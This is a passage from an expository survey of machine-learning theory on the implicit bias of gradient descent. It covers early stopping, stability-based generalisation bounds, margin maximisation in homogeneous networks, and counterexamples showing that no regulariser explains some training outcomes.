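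With η = 100, the training loss after this step is about 4 × 10⁻²¹. The next step would change the weights by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, which is too small to alter them in double-precision arithmetic. In practice, training has finished with the weights still 18° from the max-margin direction.

Large steps can also leave a lasting error of a different kind. *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* (Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026) studies datasets that are symmetric about the max-margin direction. Large steps make the weights swing back and forth across this direction, and the swings may grow before they die down. If the support vectors don't cover all the directions of the swings, later training never fully removes them. What remains becomes negligible only as the weights grow longer, and their length grows logarithmically.

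In one such dataset, larger steps left a larger angle at the end of the run, and this could not be seen from the loss alone. On other data, larger steps can leave a smaller angle. Tarmoun and colleagues leave the question of how this effect influences generalisation to future work.

### When stopping early is better

Getting closer to the limit helps only if the limit is a good classifier. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) analyses a setting where it often isn't. The inputs are Gaussian, and an input x has the label +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w*·x)), where w* is a fixed vector of true weights. The labels are noisy, so even w* gets some of them wrong. But the inputs vary in at least n directions, which makes the n training examples linearly separable. Gradient descent therefore fits every label,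 including those w* gets wrong, and converges to the max-margin direction.

As the weights grow, the predicted probability 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)) approaches 0 or 1 for almost every input, while the true probability is somewhere in between. Wu and colleagues prove that the expected logistic loss on new data goes to infinity, and that the error in the predicted probabilities never falls below a positive constant. If gradient descent stops at the right time, both the excess logistic loss and the error in the probabilities go to zero as n grows.

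The proof uses an inequality much like the one behind the standard convergence rate. For a small enough step size η and any comparison point u,

‖w(t) − u‖² / (2ηt) + L(w(t)) ≤ L(u) + ‖u‖² / (2ηt)

Let u = w*, assuming its length is finite, and suppose training stops at the first step where the training loss is no higher than L(w*). One step earlier, the loss was still at least L(w*), so the inequality gives ‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖w*‖ for the weights at that earlier step, which means they are at most twice as long as w*.

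Linear classifiers with short weight vectors have low Rademacher complexity, so their generalisation gap is small. The resulting bound on the excess logistic loss is of order ‖w*‖√(s/n), up to logarithmic factors, where s is the average squared length of an input, provided this product is not too small. The number of weights does not appear in the bound.

Shrinking the weights after training would make the probabilities less extreme without changing any predicted label. Wu and colleagues therefore also compare classification errors. They consider problems in which only a few directions affect the label and the number of dimensions exceeds n by a factor of order log n. With high probability, every classifier that fits all the training labels then has an error rate above the best possible by at least order 1/√(log n).

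Halving this lower bound requires raising the number of examples, n, to its fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion. Under weak conditions, early stopping needs only polynomially many examples to reach a given excess error. In a simulation with 1,000 examples and 2,000 dimensions, the logistic loss and classification error on new data were both low at intermediate times and rose as gradient descent began to fit every label.

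The theorem's stopping rule isn't practical because it requires knowing the training loss of w*, so we would have to use a validation set to choose when to stop. The lower bound also depends on the setting. Other researchers have found noisy, high-dimensional problems where the max-margin classifier does well, and if the classes are truly separable, there is no noise for early stopping to avoid.

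Early stopping acts much like an explicit penalty on the length of the weights. Wu and colleagues compare w(t) with the minimiser of L(w) + ‖w‖²/(2ηt). For any smooth convex loss, the angle between the two is at most 45° and the ratio of their lengths lies between 0.585 and 3.415. The penalty weakens as t grows, so stopping later regularises less.

Validation error in the 4,000-epoch run kept falling slowly instead of rising, perhaps because most labels in CIFAR-10 are correct. When labels are noisy, the best classifier may appear long before the direction of the weights gets close to the max-margin solution. Training with a fixed step size also usually stops well short of that solution. The limit in the theorem may therefore differ from both the classifier that training produces and the one we should want.

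## Can good generalisation be proved without knowing the limit?

Training usually stops well short of the max-margin direction, so a theorem about that limit doesn't guarantee that the classifier we get will do well on new data. Other proofs apply after any finite number of steps. Some use algorithmic stability, which measures how much the trained model depends on any single training example.

### Replacing one example

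Let A(S) be the weights that an algorithm A produces from a training set S. The algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if, for any two training sets S and S′ that differ in one example, and for any further example z,

E[ℓ(A(S); z) − ℓ(A(S′); z)] ≤ ε

The expectation is over the algorithm's randomness, such as the order in which SGD uses the examples. Bousquet and Elisseeff introduced uniform stability in 2002 and connected it to generalisation.

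To see the connection, draw a training set S = (z₁, …, zₙ) and a fresh example z′, and let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be the training set in which z′ takes the place of zᵢ. The model A(S) has never used z′, so its expected loss on z′ is its expected population risk. The model A(S⁽ⁱ⁾) did train on z′. By symmetry, its expected loss on z′ equals the expected loss of A(S) on its own training example zᵢ. Averaging over i gives

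E[R(A(S)) − L(A(S))] = (1/n) Σᵢ E[ℓ(A(S); z′) − ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); z′)] ≤ ε

The expected generalisation gap is therefore at most ε. The proof doesn't depend on how many models the class contains or on which solution training approaches. Low risk also requires a small training loss. An algorithm that ignores the data and always returns the same weights has ε = 0, but its risk can be high.

### How stable is SGD?

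Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, bounded ε for SGD by comparing two runs, one on S and one on S′, that make the same random choices. Suppose that each example's loss is convex, that its gradient is never longer than G, that the gradient changes by at most β times the distance the weights move, and that the step size η is at most 2/β.

With probability (n − 1)/n, a step uses an example that the two training sets share. Both runs then take a gradient step on the same smooth convex loss, which never moves them further apart. With probability 1/n the step uses the example that differs, and the distance between the runs grows by at most 2ηG. After T steps the expected distance is at most 2ηGT/n. A distance of δ changes any loss by at most Gδ, so

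ε ≤ 2G²ηT/n

T/n is the number of passes over the data. With G = 1 and η = 0.01, each pass adds 0.02 to the bound, so the bound reaches 0.2 after ten passes and 1 after 50.

More steps reduce the training loss but weaken this bound, so we have to balance the two. For the average w̄ of the weights, the stability bound is about half as large. Adding it to the standard convergence bound gives

E[R(w̄)] − R(u) ≤ D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2 + G²ηT/n

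For D = 10, G = 2 and 10,000 examples, seven passes with a step size of 0.005 guarantee an excess risk of at most 0.29. The guarantee for a single pass was 0.2. Unlike the one-pass proof, this argument still works when SGD reuses its data, but it gives no reason to expect extra passes to help.

Adding a penalty (μ/2)‖w‖² on the weights removes the dependence on T. Each step then pulls the two runs towards each other, and Hardt and colleagues obtain a bound of 2G²/(μn) for any number of steps. Here G also includes the gradient of the penalty.

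Without convexity, a step on a shared example can push the runs apart. Hardt and colleagues therefore assume that the step size shrinks like c/t. SGD usually takes many steps before it first uses the example that differs, and by then its steps are small. For losses between 0 and 1, the bound is of order T^(βc/(βc+1))/n. With 50,000 examples, ten passes and c = G = 1, the full formula gives 0.04 if β = 1 but 3.5 if β = 10, which is vacuous. No uniform stability bound can be small for a training procedure that also fits random labels.

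In practice SGD often uses momentum, which moves the weights along a decaying sum of past gradients. Hardt and colleagues conjectured that this might speed up training but worsen generalisation. For smooth convex losses, Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026) prove in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* a stability bound that is larger than the one for plain SGD by a factor of order 1/(1 − m)^(3/2), where m is the fraction of the previous sum kept at each step. This is about 32 for the common choice m = 0.9, and it doesn't grow with the number of steps or examples.

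### Counting small margins

For separable data there are sharper results. Shamir (2021), in *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data*, proves that after T steps on n examples, the error rate on new data is at most of order

1/(γ²T) + 1/(γ²n)

up to logarithmic factors. Inputs have length at most 1, and γ is a margin that some linear classifier achieves on every example the distribution can produce, not only on the training set. The result covers gradient descent and, on average, SGD.

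The proof uses only the current training loss. Take the exponential loss, with the labels folded into the inputs, and suppose that the average training loss has fallen to ε. Let v be the unit vector in the max-margin direction. The vector u = v log(1/ε)/γ gives every example a loss of at most ε. As in the early-stopping proof, convexity keeps the weights at most twice as long as u until their loss falls below that of u, so

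‖w‖ ≤ 2‖u‖ = 2 log(1/ε)/γ

The average loss is ε, so at most a fraction p of the examples can have a loss above ε/p. Every other example has w·x ≥ log(p/ε). Dividing by the length of w shows that these examples have a margin of at least

(γ/2) (1 − log(1/p)/log(1/ε))

If the training loss is 10⁻⁶, for instance, at least 99.9% of the training examples have a margin of γ/4 or more. If all but a fraction p of the training examples have a margin of at least m, a standard bound then limits the error rate on new data to order p + 1/(m²n). Since ε is at most 1/(γ²T) for the exponential loss, a suitable choice of p gives the result.

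Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for γ = 0.1 and 50,000 examples is 10.2% after 1,000 steps and 0.4% after 50,000. It keeps falling towards 0.2% as training continues. This is consistent with early stopping helping in logistic regression with noisy labels, because no classifier gets every new example right in that setting.

This proof shows that the weights reach a fairly large margin on most examples, which happens long before they get close to the max-margin direction. It can't show that they approach that direction, because the margins in the proof never exceed γ/2. If all we knew was the distance between the weights' direction and its limit, we couldn't be sure that every margin was positive until that distance fell below γ. The distance shrinks like 1/log T, so this could take more than e^(1/γ) steps.

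Shamir measured the difference on MNIST, using linear classifiers to tell fours from sevens. After removing 212 of the 14,117 images to make the data separable, the largest margin γ was 0.0187, so e^(1/γ) was about 10²³. Gradient descent ran for 100,000 steps on 10,000 of the remaining images. At the end, the normalised weight vector was still at least 0.56 from the max-margin vector, an angle of more than 32°. Yet the test error had levelled off below 2%, close to the training error, and the classifier never noticeably overfit.

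The theorem explains the shape of this curve better than its height. With γ = 0.0187 and n = 10,000, the term 1/(γ²n) is 0.29 before it is multiplied by any constants. Shamir notes that the bounds apply to the worst-case dataset. On one such dataset, a small group of examples conflicts with the majority early in training, and gradient descent needs on the order of n/γ² steps to classify every training example correctly.

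### Stability when the loss is falling

Schliserman and Koren (2022), in *Stability vs Implicit Bias of Gradient Methods on Separable Data and Beyond*, derive the same rate from stability, without using margins on the training set. Their bound covers the test loss as well as the error rate.

The bound of Hardt and colleagues grows in proportion to T because it allows every gradient to have the maximum length G. On separable data the gradients shrink. For the logistic and exponential losses, with inputs of length at most 1, an example's gradient is never longer than its loss. Suppose we run gradient descent with and without example i. At each step the distance between the runs grows by at most η/n times the loss on that example. Averaging over i, the distance after T steps is at most

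(η/n) Σₜ L(w(t))

The training loss falls roughly like 1/t, so this sum grows only logarithmically. With the logistic loss and a step size of 1/2, the expected test loss is at most of order

log²T/(γ²T) + log²T/(γ²n)

Suppose γ = 0.3 and n = 50,000. As T goes from 50,000 to 500,000, the second term rises from 0.026 to 0.038, ignoring constants, while the bound of Hardt and colleagues rises from 1 to 10. In their analysis, a lower training loss comes with a larger gap, whereas here it also makes the algorithm more stable.

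The error rate has the same bound up to a constant, because the logistic loss on a misclassified example is at least log 2. The log²T factor is consistent with Soudry and colleagues' result that the validation loss eventually rises if the limiting classifier makes even one mistake. But the rise is very slow, and in this example the second term doesn't reach 1 until T is about 10²⁹.

*Tight Risk Bounds for Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, a later paper by Schliserman and Koren, gives an even simpler proof. It uses only the fact that gradient descent reaches a low training loss with a short weight vector. Uniform convergence over all short linear classifiers then gives the same rate, without using stability or the limit. The paper also proves a nearly matching lower bound on the test loss, so these rates can't be improved much in the worst case.

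Uniform convergence gives a useful bound here only if γ²n is large. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, γ²n is about 1/8 when the inputs are rescaled to length 1. The term 1/(γ²n) is then about 8, so the bound is vacuous, as their theorem implies.

### Losses with polynomial tails

The finite-time bounds and the margin of the limit give the same rate for the logistic loss, but different rates for a loss that falls like u^(−b) for large u. Ji and colleagues showed that, for such a loss, the margin of the limit direction can be as small as order n^(−1/(b+1)). With a margin this small, a standard margin bound of order 1/(margin² × n) gives the limit direction an error rate of order n^(−(b−1)/(b+1)).

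The stability bound of Schliserman and Koren is of order T^(−b/(b+2)) + T^(2/(b+2))/n, which is smallest when T is about n. Treating γ as a constant and ignoring other constants, we can compare the two guarantees for 50,000 examples:

| Tail of the loss | Stopping at T = n | Margin of the limit direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1/u | n^(−1/3) = 0.027 | 1 (vacuous) |
| 1/u² | n^(−1/2) = 0.0045 | n^(−1/3) = 0.027 |
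| 1/u⁴ | n^(−2/3) = 0.0007 | n^(−3/5) = 0.0015 |

The stability bound also worsens if training continues. For the tail 1/u, the total bound is about 0.05 at T = n, 0.14 at T = 10n and 0.59 at T = 100n. According to Schliserman and Koren, the test loss itself can worsen in this way, although the error rate may not.

The table compares two upper bounds, so it doesn't prove that the stopped classifier makes fewer mistakes. Much of the difference comes from judging the limit by its smallest margin. In the earlier dataset, with 1,000 copies of one input and one copy of another, the limiting direction had a small margin on only one of the 1,001 examples.

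Shamir shows that with a tail u^(−b), all but a fraction p of the training examples eventually have a margin above (γ/2)p^(1/b). Substituting this margin for m in the logistic case's bound of order p + 1/(m²n), and choosing p = n^(−b/(b+2)), gives an error rate of order n^(−b/(b+2)) up to logarithms. This matches the rate from stopping at T = n, and it holds however long training continues. The limit direction therefore has a useful guarantee for the tail 1/u, though not one that comes from its smallest margin.

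### Problems that no regulariser explains

In all these examples, SGD on a linear model behaves somewhat as if it were penalising long weight vectors. A natural conjecture is that whenever SGD generalises, it approximately minimises the training loss plus some penalty r(w), called a regulariser. Researchers have tested this conjecture on convex problems, where the one-pass rate already proves that SGD learns.

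Dauber, Feder and colleagues first show in *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?* that no single regulariser works for every problem. Their basic construction has two weights, w = (w₁, w₂), which start at (0, 0). If the first loss is half the squared distance from w to the line w₂ = 1, gradient descent moves straight up and stops at (0, 1).

In the second problem, the minimisers are only the right half of that line, the points (a, 1) with a ≥ 0. The loss is again half the squared distance to the nearest minimiser, but the squared length of a vector (x, y) is now x² + xy + y². At first the nearest minimiser is the endpoint (0, 1), and the xy term pushes the weights to the right as they rise. Once they are far enough to the right, the nearest minimiser is no longer the endpoint, and the weights move straight up. With infinitely small steps, we can solve the equations exactly, and training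 ends at (0.19, 1).

Both (0, 1) and (0.19, 1) minimise both losses. If training always reached the minimiser with the smallest penalty r, the first problem would imply r(0, 1) ≤ r(0.19, 1) and the second would imply the reverse, so the two penalties would be equal. But a strongly convex penalty, such as ‖w‖², is lower at the midpoint between two points with equal penalties. The midpoint also minimises both losses, so training would have reached it. Therefore, no strongly convex penalty is consistent with both runs.

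The regulariser could still differ from problem to problem. Dauber and colleagues let it depend on the data distribution, though not on the particular sample, and construct a high-dimensional problem that rules out every strongly convex regulariser. For regularisers in general, they consider the set of solutions whose training loss and regulariser value are both no higher than SGD's. In a similar problem, with probability at least 1/10, this set is so large that membership alone can't guarantee generalisation. For some other data distribution, it contains a solution that fits the sample but has high risk.

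All the solutions in that set might still generalise well on the original problem, but the penalty alone doesn't guarantee it. We would need to know more about the problem. Dauber and colleagues also note that SGD is stable in their examples, so stability can explain good generalisation where a regulariser can't. They don't extend these results to problems with many more examples than weights. In those problems, uniform convergence holds for every solution within a fixed distance of the origin, and that limit on distance is enough to explain good generalisation.

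Kale and colleagues found the result unsatisfactory for two reasons. First, the difference in penalty between SGD's solution and a better one can be vanishingly small, so SGD might still be approximately minimising the penalised loss. Second, explicit regularisation with ‖w‖² learns just as well as SGD in these problems. They therefore looked for problems where SGD succeeds and regularised training fails.

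In this construction, each example has a vector x of random bits and a label y, which is +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. The loss is y times the length of w − e₁, counting only the coordinates where x is 1, with e₁ = (1, 0, 0, …). Averaged over y, the loss is 0.2 times that length, which is convex and smallest at w = e₁. One pass of SGD therefore learns the problem at the usual 1/√n rate.

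A coordinate may be 1 in every training example with y = −1 and 0 in every training example with y = +1. Increasing the weight on that coordinate lowers the training loss but raises the average loss on new data. With n training examples, each coordinate has a 2^(−n) probability of showing this pattern, so with 20 examples and a million coordinates, the probability that at least one does is about 60%.

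To block the loophole, a penalty on ‖w‖² has to be strong, but a strong penalty pulls the weights away from e₁ towards zero. Kale and colleagues extend the argument to any regulariser chosen before seeing the data, even if its strength is tuned to the sample afterwards. For each one, there is a convex problem where the excess risk of regularised training stays above a constant while SGD's goes to zero. The restriction on the regulariser is necessary because a penalty that could depend on the sample in any way could be made smallest at whatever weights SGD returned, and it would then not explain why those weights generalise.

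These problems are convex only on average, since the loss on an example with y = −1 is not convex. The simple version also needs exponentially many weights, although the authors describe one with a number of weights proportional to n. They find a similar failure in a small two-layer network with a restricted first layer, where minimising the training loss fails but one pass of SGD succeeds. They say it would be a stretch to claim that practical networks look like their constructions.

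### After the first pass

SGD's good generalisation in these problems depends on using each example once. Vansover-Hager and colleagues showed that for convex losses with sharp corners, a second pass over the data can ruin it, and stability helps to explain why.

On a smooth convex loss, a small gradient step never moves two runs further apart, but on a loss with a corner it can. For example, with the loss |w| and a step size of 0.1, two runs at 0.001 and −0.001 move to −0.099 and 0.099, so the distance between them grows from 0.002 to 0.198. Such steps add a term of order η√T to the stability bound, where η is the step size and T is the number of steps. With a step size of 1/√n, this term is already about 1 after one pass over the n training examples, so the bound is useless there, even though the one-pass proof guarantees a low risk.

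From the second pass onwards, the stability bound is correct up to constants. The construction of Vansover-Hager and colleagues has more than 2ⁿ candidates for a bad direction, and each example penalises a random half of them. A given candidate is penalised by none of the n training examples with probability 2^(−n), so there is a good chance that at least one candidate is never penalised. SGD can't identify such a direction during the first pass because it hasn't yet processed all the examples. If it draws examples at random instead of in passes, it can do so after about n log n steps.

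For smooth losses, Hardt and colleagues' bound rules out overfitting this fast. With G = 1, 10,000 examples and a step size of 1/√n = 0.01, the generalisation gap after two passes is at most 0.04. Vansover-Hager and colleagues leave open exactly how the risk behaves with smooth losses, and whether rapid overfitting can occur where uniform convergence holds, as it does for linear classifiers with weight vectors of small norm.

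Their theorem gives the order of the excess risk, which can be far from its size in practice. For runs of at least 34 passes, the constant in their lower bound is about 1/24,000. The loss is also artificial, because its gradients have to depend on past examples through tiny changes in the weights. Logistic regression on data separable with a margin has no such mechanism, and the results of Shamir and of Schliserman and Koren for that setting hold for any number of passes.

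These proofs can guarantee low risk without identifying the classifier that training produces. In the example with 1,000 copies of one input, the exponential loss and the loss 1/u led to very different directions. The same stability argument covers both losses, because it compares two runs of the same algorithm and bounds only the distance between them. We still need to characterise the implicit bias to predict the direction of either run.

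## Does the max-margin result hold for deep networks?

For linear classifiers, the max-margin theorem predicts the direction the weights converge to. A weaker version holds for many deep networks, but it applies only after training has fitted the data.

### Homogeneous networks

The extension depends on how a network's output changes when we rescale its weights. Consider a network with one hidden layer whose neurons use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z):

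f(w; x) = Σⱼ bⱼ max(0, aⱼ·x)

Here aⱼ contains the incoming weights of neuron j, bⱼ is its outgoing weight, and w contains all the weights. Doubling w doubles every aⱼ·x and every bⱼ, so the output quadruples.

A network is homogeneous of degree k if multiplying all its weights by any c > 0 multiplies its output by c^k. The network above has degree 2, and a ReLU network with k layers of weights has degree k. Convolutional layers preserve homogeneity. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, break it, and so do bias terms (constants added to a neuron's input) after the first layer.

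Lengthening the weights of a homogeneous network changes none of its predicted labels, so only their direction matters, as in the linear case. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, therefore compare directions by the normalised margin:

minᵢ yᵢ f(w; xᵢ) / ‖w‖^k

The direction with the largest normalised margin solves

minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ f(w; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i

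This is the support vector machine problem with the network's output in place of w·xᵢ.

### Why the margin rises

Lyu and Li assume that the loss has an exponential tail and that at some time it falls below a threshold. For the exponential loss, summed over the examples, the threshold is 1. A single misclassified example would contribute at least 1, so below the threshold the network classifies every training example correctly. From then on, if the steps are infinitely small, the smoothed margin

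log(1/L(w)) / ‖w‖^k

never decreases. Its numerator differs from the smallest yᵢ f(w; xᵢ) by at most log n, so the smoothed and normalised margins become equal as the weights grow.

The proof is short if we ignore the points where ReLU has no derivative. Write qᵢ for yᵢ f(w; xᵢ). Homogeneity implies w·∇qᵢ = kqᵢ, and every qᵢ is at least log(1/L), so

−w·∇L = k Σᵢ qᵢe^(−qᵢ) ≥ kL log(1/L)

The left-hand side, divided by ‖w‖², is the rate at which log ‖w‖ grows. The loss falls at the rate ‖∇L‖², which is at least (w·∇L)²/‖w‖². Together, these facts imply that log log(1/L) grows at least k times as fast as log ‖w‖. The logarithm of the smoothed margin is log log(1/L) − k log ‖w‖, so the smoothed margin can't fall.

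The smoothed margin rises strictly unless the gradient is parallel to w, in which case the direction of the weights stays the same. Since the margin can't rise without limit, there must be later and later times at which the gradient is almost parallel to w. Lyu and Li use this to show that any limiting direction, suitably rescaled, satisfies

w = Σᵢ αᵢ∇qᵢ(w), where αᵢ ≥ 0, and αᵢ = 0 whenever qᵢ(w) > 1

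These are the KKT conditions of the margin problem. In a linear model, ∇qᵢ is the input multiplied by its label, so they reduce to the conditions in the linear proof.

The theorem covers gradient descent with finite steps only if the network is smooth, which excludes ReLU networks. It also doesn't cover Adam or Muon, which lead to solutions of different margin-maximisation problems.

Lyu and Li didn't prove that the weights converge to a single direction, and they constructed a smooth homogeneous function on which the direction circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved that this can't happen for homogeneous networks built from standard layers, again with infinitely small steps. Their proof assumes a condition that excludes functions that oscillate endlessly. Under this condition, the normalised weights trace a path of finite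 length, so they converge, and so does the normalised margin of every training example. In experiments with SGD on CIFAR-10, the margins settled in a homogeneous version of AlexNet and in a standard DenseNet, which has skip connections and biases.

Both theorems apply only late in training, once the network fits the data, and neither explains how it came to do so. The weights by then may generalise well or badly, as in Liu and colleagues' two ResNet18 runs. If the network were homogeneous, both runs would meet the theorems' condition, but each would be guaranteed only to approach some KKT point.

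### A larger margin without better accuracy

Lyu and Li trained a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST using SGD. With a constant learning rate, the network fitted the training set after about 100 epochs, and its normalised margin then rose slowly. Raising the learning rate as the loss fell made the margin grow much faster. The table shows the margin of one such network, divided by the product of the norms of its layers' weights.

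| Epochs | Training loss | Normalised margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000057 | 99.3% |
| 75 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.000095 | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.00013 | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 0.00046 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸⁸² | 0.00118 | 99.1% |

The margin grew about 21-fold while test accuracy fell by 0.2 points. On CIFAR-10, the margin of a 14-layer network also grew, and its test accuracy barely changed. Margins also grew in versions with biases in every layer, which the theorem doesn't cover.

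Lyu and Li did find one benefit of the larger margin. The longer they trained the MNIST network, the more they had to alter an image before the network misclassified it, and this was true of test images as well as training images. Theory predicts some improvement on the training images, because the normalised margin divided by a limit on how fast the output can change with the input is a lower bound on the size of the alteration needed.

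So the theorem correctly predicts that the margin rises, but in these runs the rise doesn't account for the network's accuracy on new data, which was already at its best by epoch 38.

### A limit that is not even a local optimum

In the linear theorem, the KKT conditions guarantee the largest margin because the constraints are linear in w. A deep network's constraints are not linear in its weights, so a KKT point may be only the constrained equivalent of a point where the gradient is zero, which need not maximise the margin.

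Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, give an example with two inputs, (1, 1/4) and (−1, 1/4), both labelled +1, and a ReLU network with two hidden neurons. Suppose that at the start the first neuron is active on both inputs, meaning that aⱼ·x is positive, and has a positive outgoing weight. Suppose also that the second neuron is inactive on both. An inactive neuron outputs zero and has zero gradient, so the second neuron's weights never change. The first neuron has to classify both inputs alone. After rescaling, training approaches

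a₁ = (0, 2), b₁ = 2, a₂ = (0, 0), b₂ = 0

The output on each input is 2 × 2 × 1/4 = 1, and the squared length of the weights is 8.

The normalised margin is much larger if each neuron handles one input. A neuron that handles an input x alone needs weights with a squared length of at least 2/‖x‖, which is 1.94 here. The two neurons don't interfere, because each is inactive on the other's input. The total squared length is therefore 3.88, which gives a normalised margin of 0.26 instead of 0.125.

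A small change to the weights improves on the limit. Tilting a₁ to (0.01, 1.96) keeps the output on the first input at 1 but lowers the output on the second to 0.96. The second neuron can supply the missing 0.04 with weights of squared length 0.08. The total squared length then falls from 8 to 7.92. Arbitrarily small tilts also lower it, so the limit is not even a local optimum.

It can also be arbitrarily bad. If the inputs are (1, h) and (−1, h), the single neuron needs a squared length of 2/h, which is 200 when h = 0.01, while two neurons need less than 4.

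Vardi and colleagues show that standard random initialisation meets the starting condition with positive probability. If the incoming weights have uniformly random directions and each outgoing weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, that probability is only about 0.6%, including cases where the neurons swap roles. The example therefore refutes a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that such failures are common in large networks.

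Fully connected linear networks, which have several layers but no activation function, always converge to the largest margin in weight space once the loss is small enough. In two-layer ReLU networks without shared weights, the limit is a local optimum of the margin, though not necessarily a global one, if every hidden neuron receives a non-zero input on every training example. With three or more layers, that condition doesn't always guarantee even a local optimum.

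### Short weights and simple functions

Even if training reached the largest margin in weight space, we would still need to know which function the network computes, because the same preference for weights with a small norm can favour different functions in different architectures.

In linear networks, the classifier with the shortest weights depends on the architecture. A two-layer diagonal network computes Σⱼ aⱼbⱼxⱼ, where aⱼ and bⱼ are single numbers, so it is a linear classifier with coefficients βⱼ = aⱼbⱼ. For a given βⱼ, the shortest weights have |aⱼ| = |bⱼ|, and their squares add up to 2|βⱼ|. The shortest weights that meet the margin constraints therefore minimise the sum of |βⱼ|, which favours classifiers that use few features. In a fully connected linear network, they minimise the Euclidean length of β instead.

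For the single example (1, 2) used in the comparison with boosting, the largest-margin direction is (1, 2) under the Euclidean norm and (0, 1) under the L1 norm. The fully connected network approaches (1, 2), but the diagonal network may not approach (0, 1). Vardi and colleagues start the diagonal network from a = b = (1, 0). The second feature's weights are then zero and have zero gradient, so they stay at zero and the network uses only the first feature. A two-layer linear network without shared weights does reach the largest margin if every hidden neuron keeps non-zero incoming weights in the limit.

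The scale of the starting weights also matters when training is finite. Vardi describes results on diagonal networks trained until the loss reaches a fixed value such as 10⁻¹⁰. If the starting weights are large relative to that value, training produces a classifier with a small Euclidean norm instead of one that uses few features, even though infinite training would lead to the same limit at either scale.

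Some generalisation bounds for non-linear networks use margins in weight space. Vardi notes that it is unclear how tight these bounds are, or whether they would be small with realistic amounts of data.

### Very wide two-layer networks

Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, describe the learned function itself when the hidden layer is infinitely wide. They measure it by its variation norm, which is in effect the smallest sum of squared weights that such a network needs to compute it. For a ReLU neuron with input weights aⱼ and output weight bⱼ, ‖aⱼ‖² + bⱼ² is at least 2‖aⱼ‖|bⱼ|. The norm therefore adds up the neurons' sizes, ‖aⱼ‖|bⱼ|, instead of the squares of those sizes, which favours functions that need few distinct neurons.

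Under the theorem's assumptions, training converges to the function with the largest margin among those with a variation norm of at most 1. This is a global optimum, which a KKT point need not be. The theorem assumes that the starting neurons cover every direction, as Gaussian initialisation does in the infinite-width limit. In the example with inputs (1, 1/4) and (−1, 1/4), there would then always be some neurons that respond to only one input.

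The theorem also assumes that the distribution of neuron directions and the relative influence of the training examples both converge during training. Chizat and Bach leave proving this convergence as an open problem. The theorem's proof needs a differentiable activation, such as the square of ReLU. For ReLU itself, they have only a partial result, which relies on an assumption they call "arguably too strong". They don't estimate how wide the network must be or how long training takes.

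A description of the function makes it possible to prove a generalisation bound. Suppose that the classes are already well separated when we look at only r of the d input dimensions. Let R be the largest length of an input and Δ the smallest distance between the classes in those r dimensions. Ignoring constants and smaller terms, the error rate on new data is at most about

(R/Δ)^((r+3)/2) / √n

The total number of dimensions d doesn't appear in the exponent. If we train only the second layer (the outgoing weights) and leave the hidden neurons at their random values, the limit is a different max-margin function, and the same bound holds only with r = d. For R/Δ = 10 and two relevant dimensions out of 15, the bound becomes informative at around 10⁵ examples when we train both layers and around 10¹⁸ when we train only the second.

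These are upper bounds, so the true difference could be smaller. But Chizat and Bach also compared the two methods on ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden neurons, using data in which only two dimensions determined the class. Training both layers gave a lower test error in high dimensions.

### Regression with a single ReLU neuron

With squared loss, the weights can converge to a finite solution, so the path they take may permanently affect the result. For linear regression, we can still describe that solution as the one nearest the starting weights. Vardi and Shamir (2020) prove in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* that no such description exists for a single ReLU neuron, max(0, w·x).

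They train on three examples, starting from zero weights:

| Input | Target |
|---|---|
| (3, −1, 0) | 16 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 18 |
| (0, γ, γ) | 0 |

The weights (5, −1, s) fit all three examples for every γ ≥ 0 and s ≤ 0. The shortest solution is (5, −1, 0). Training finds it when γ = 0, but ends with s ≈ −0.04 when γ = 1, s ≈ −0.11 when γ = 2 and s ≈ −0.21 when γ = 5.

The third example causes the difference. Early in training w₂ is positive, so the neuron's output on this example is above its target of zero, and the gradient pushes w₃ down. Later w₂ falls far enough to make the neuron inactive on the example. Since the other two inputs have a zero in the third position, w₃ never changes again. With a larger γ, w₃ falls further before the neuron becomes inactive.

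Suppose training always converged to the solution with the smallest value of some function r(w). Each of the four endpoints fits the data for all four values of γ, so r would need the same value at all four endpoints. Rotating the inputs rotates the endpoints, and scaling the targets scales them. Vardi and Shamir use these two facts to link any two non-zero weight vectors by a chain of such equalities. So r must be constant except possibly at zero, and it gives no information about which solution training reaches.

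Dauber and colleagues had ruled out some regularisers using specially constructed convex losses, whereas this result concerns a standard model and loss. It rules out only an exact description that doesn't depend on the data. Vardi and Shamir also prove that if training from zero fits the data, its solution is at most twice as long as the shortest one, because the weights never get farther from any solution that fits. For γ = 5, the solution is only about 0.1% longer than the shortest. A bound on length is enough for a generalisation guarantee.

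The theorem applies to a single neuron whose weights start at exactly zero, and it takes the slope of ReLU at zero to be positive so that training can begin. Vardi and Shamir reach a similar conclusion for a hidden neuron that has a trainable outgoing weight and starts very close to zero, but part of their argument relies on simulations. In that case, the only preference a function of the weights can express is for incoming and outgoing weights of equal length.

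Very wide networks can be easier to describe. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) approximates a wide ReLU network with one hidden layer by a linear model around its starting weights, then uses the linear model's implicit bias to describe the function the network learns. This approach depends on the weights staying close to where they started.

### Networks that are not homogeneous

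Most modern networks aren't homogeneous, because they have skip connections, biases or activations such as GELU (a smooth version of ReLU). *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to networks that become approximately homogeneous as their weights grow.

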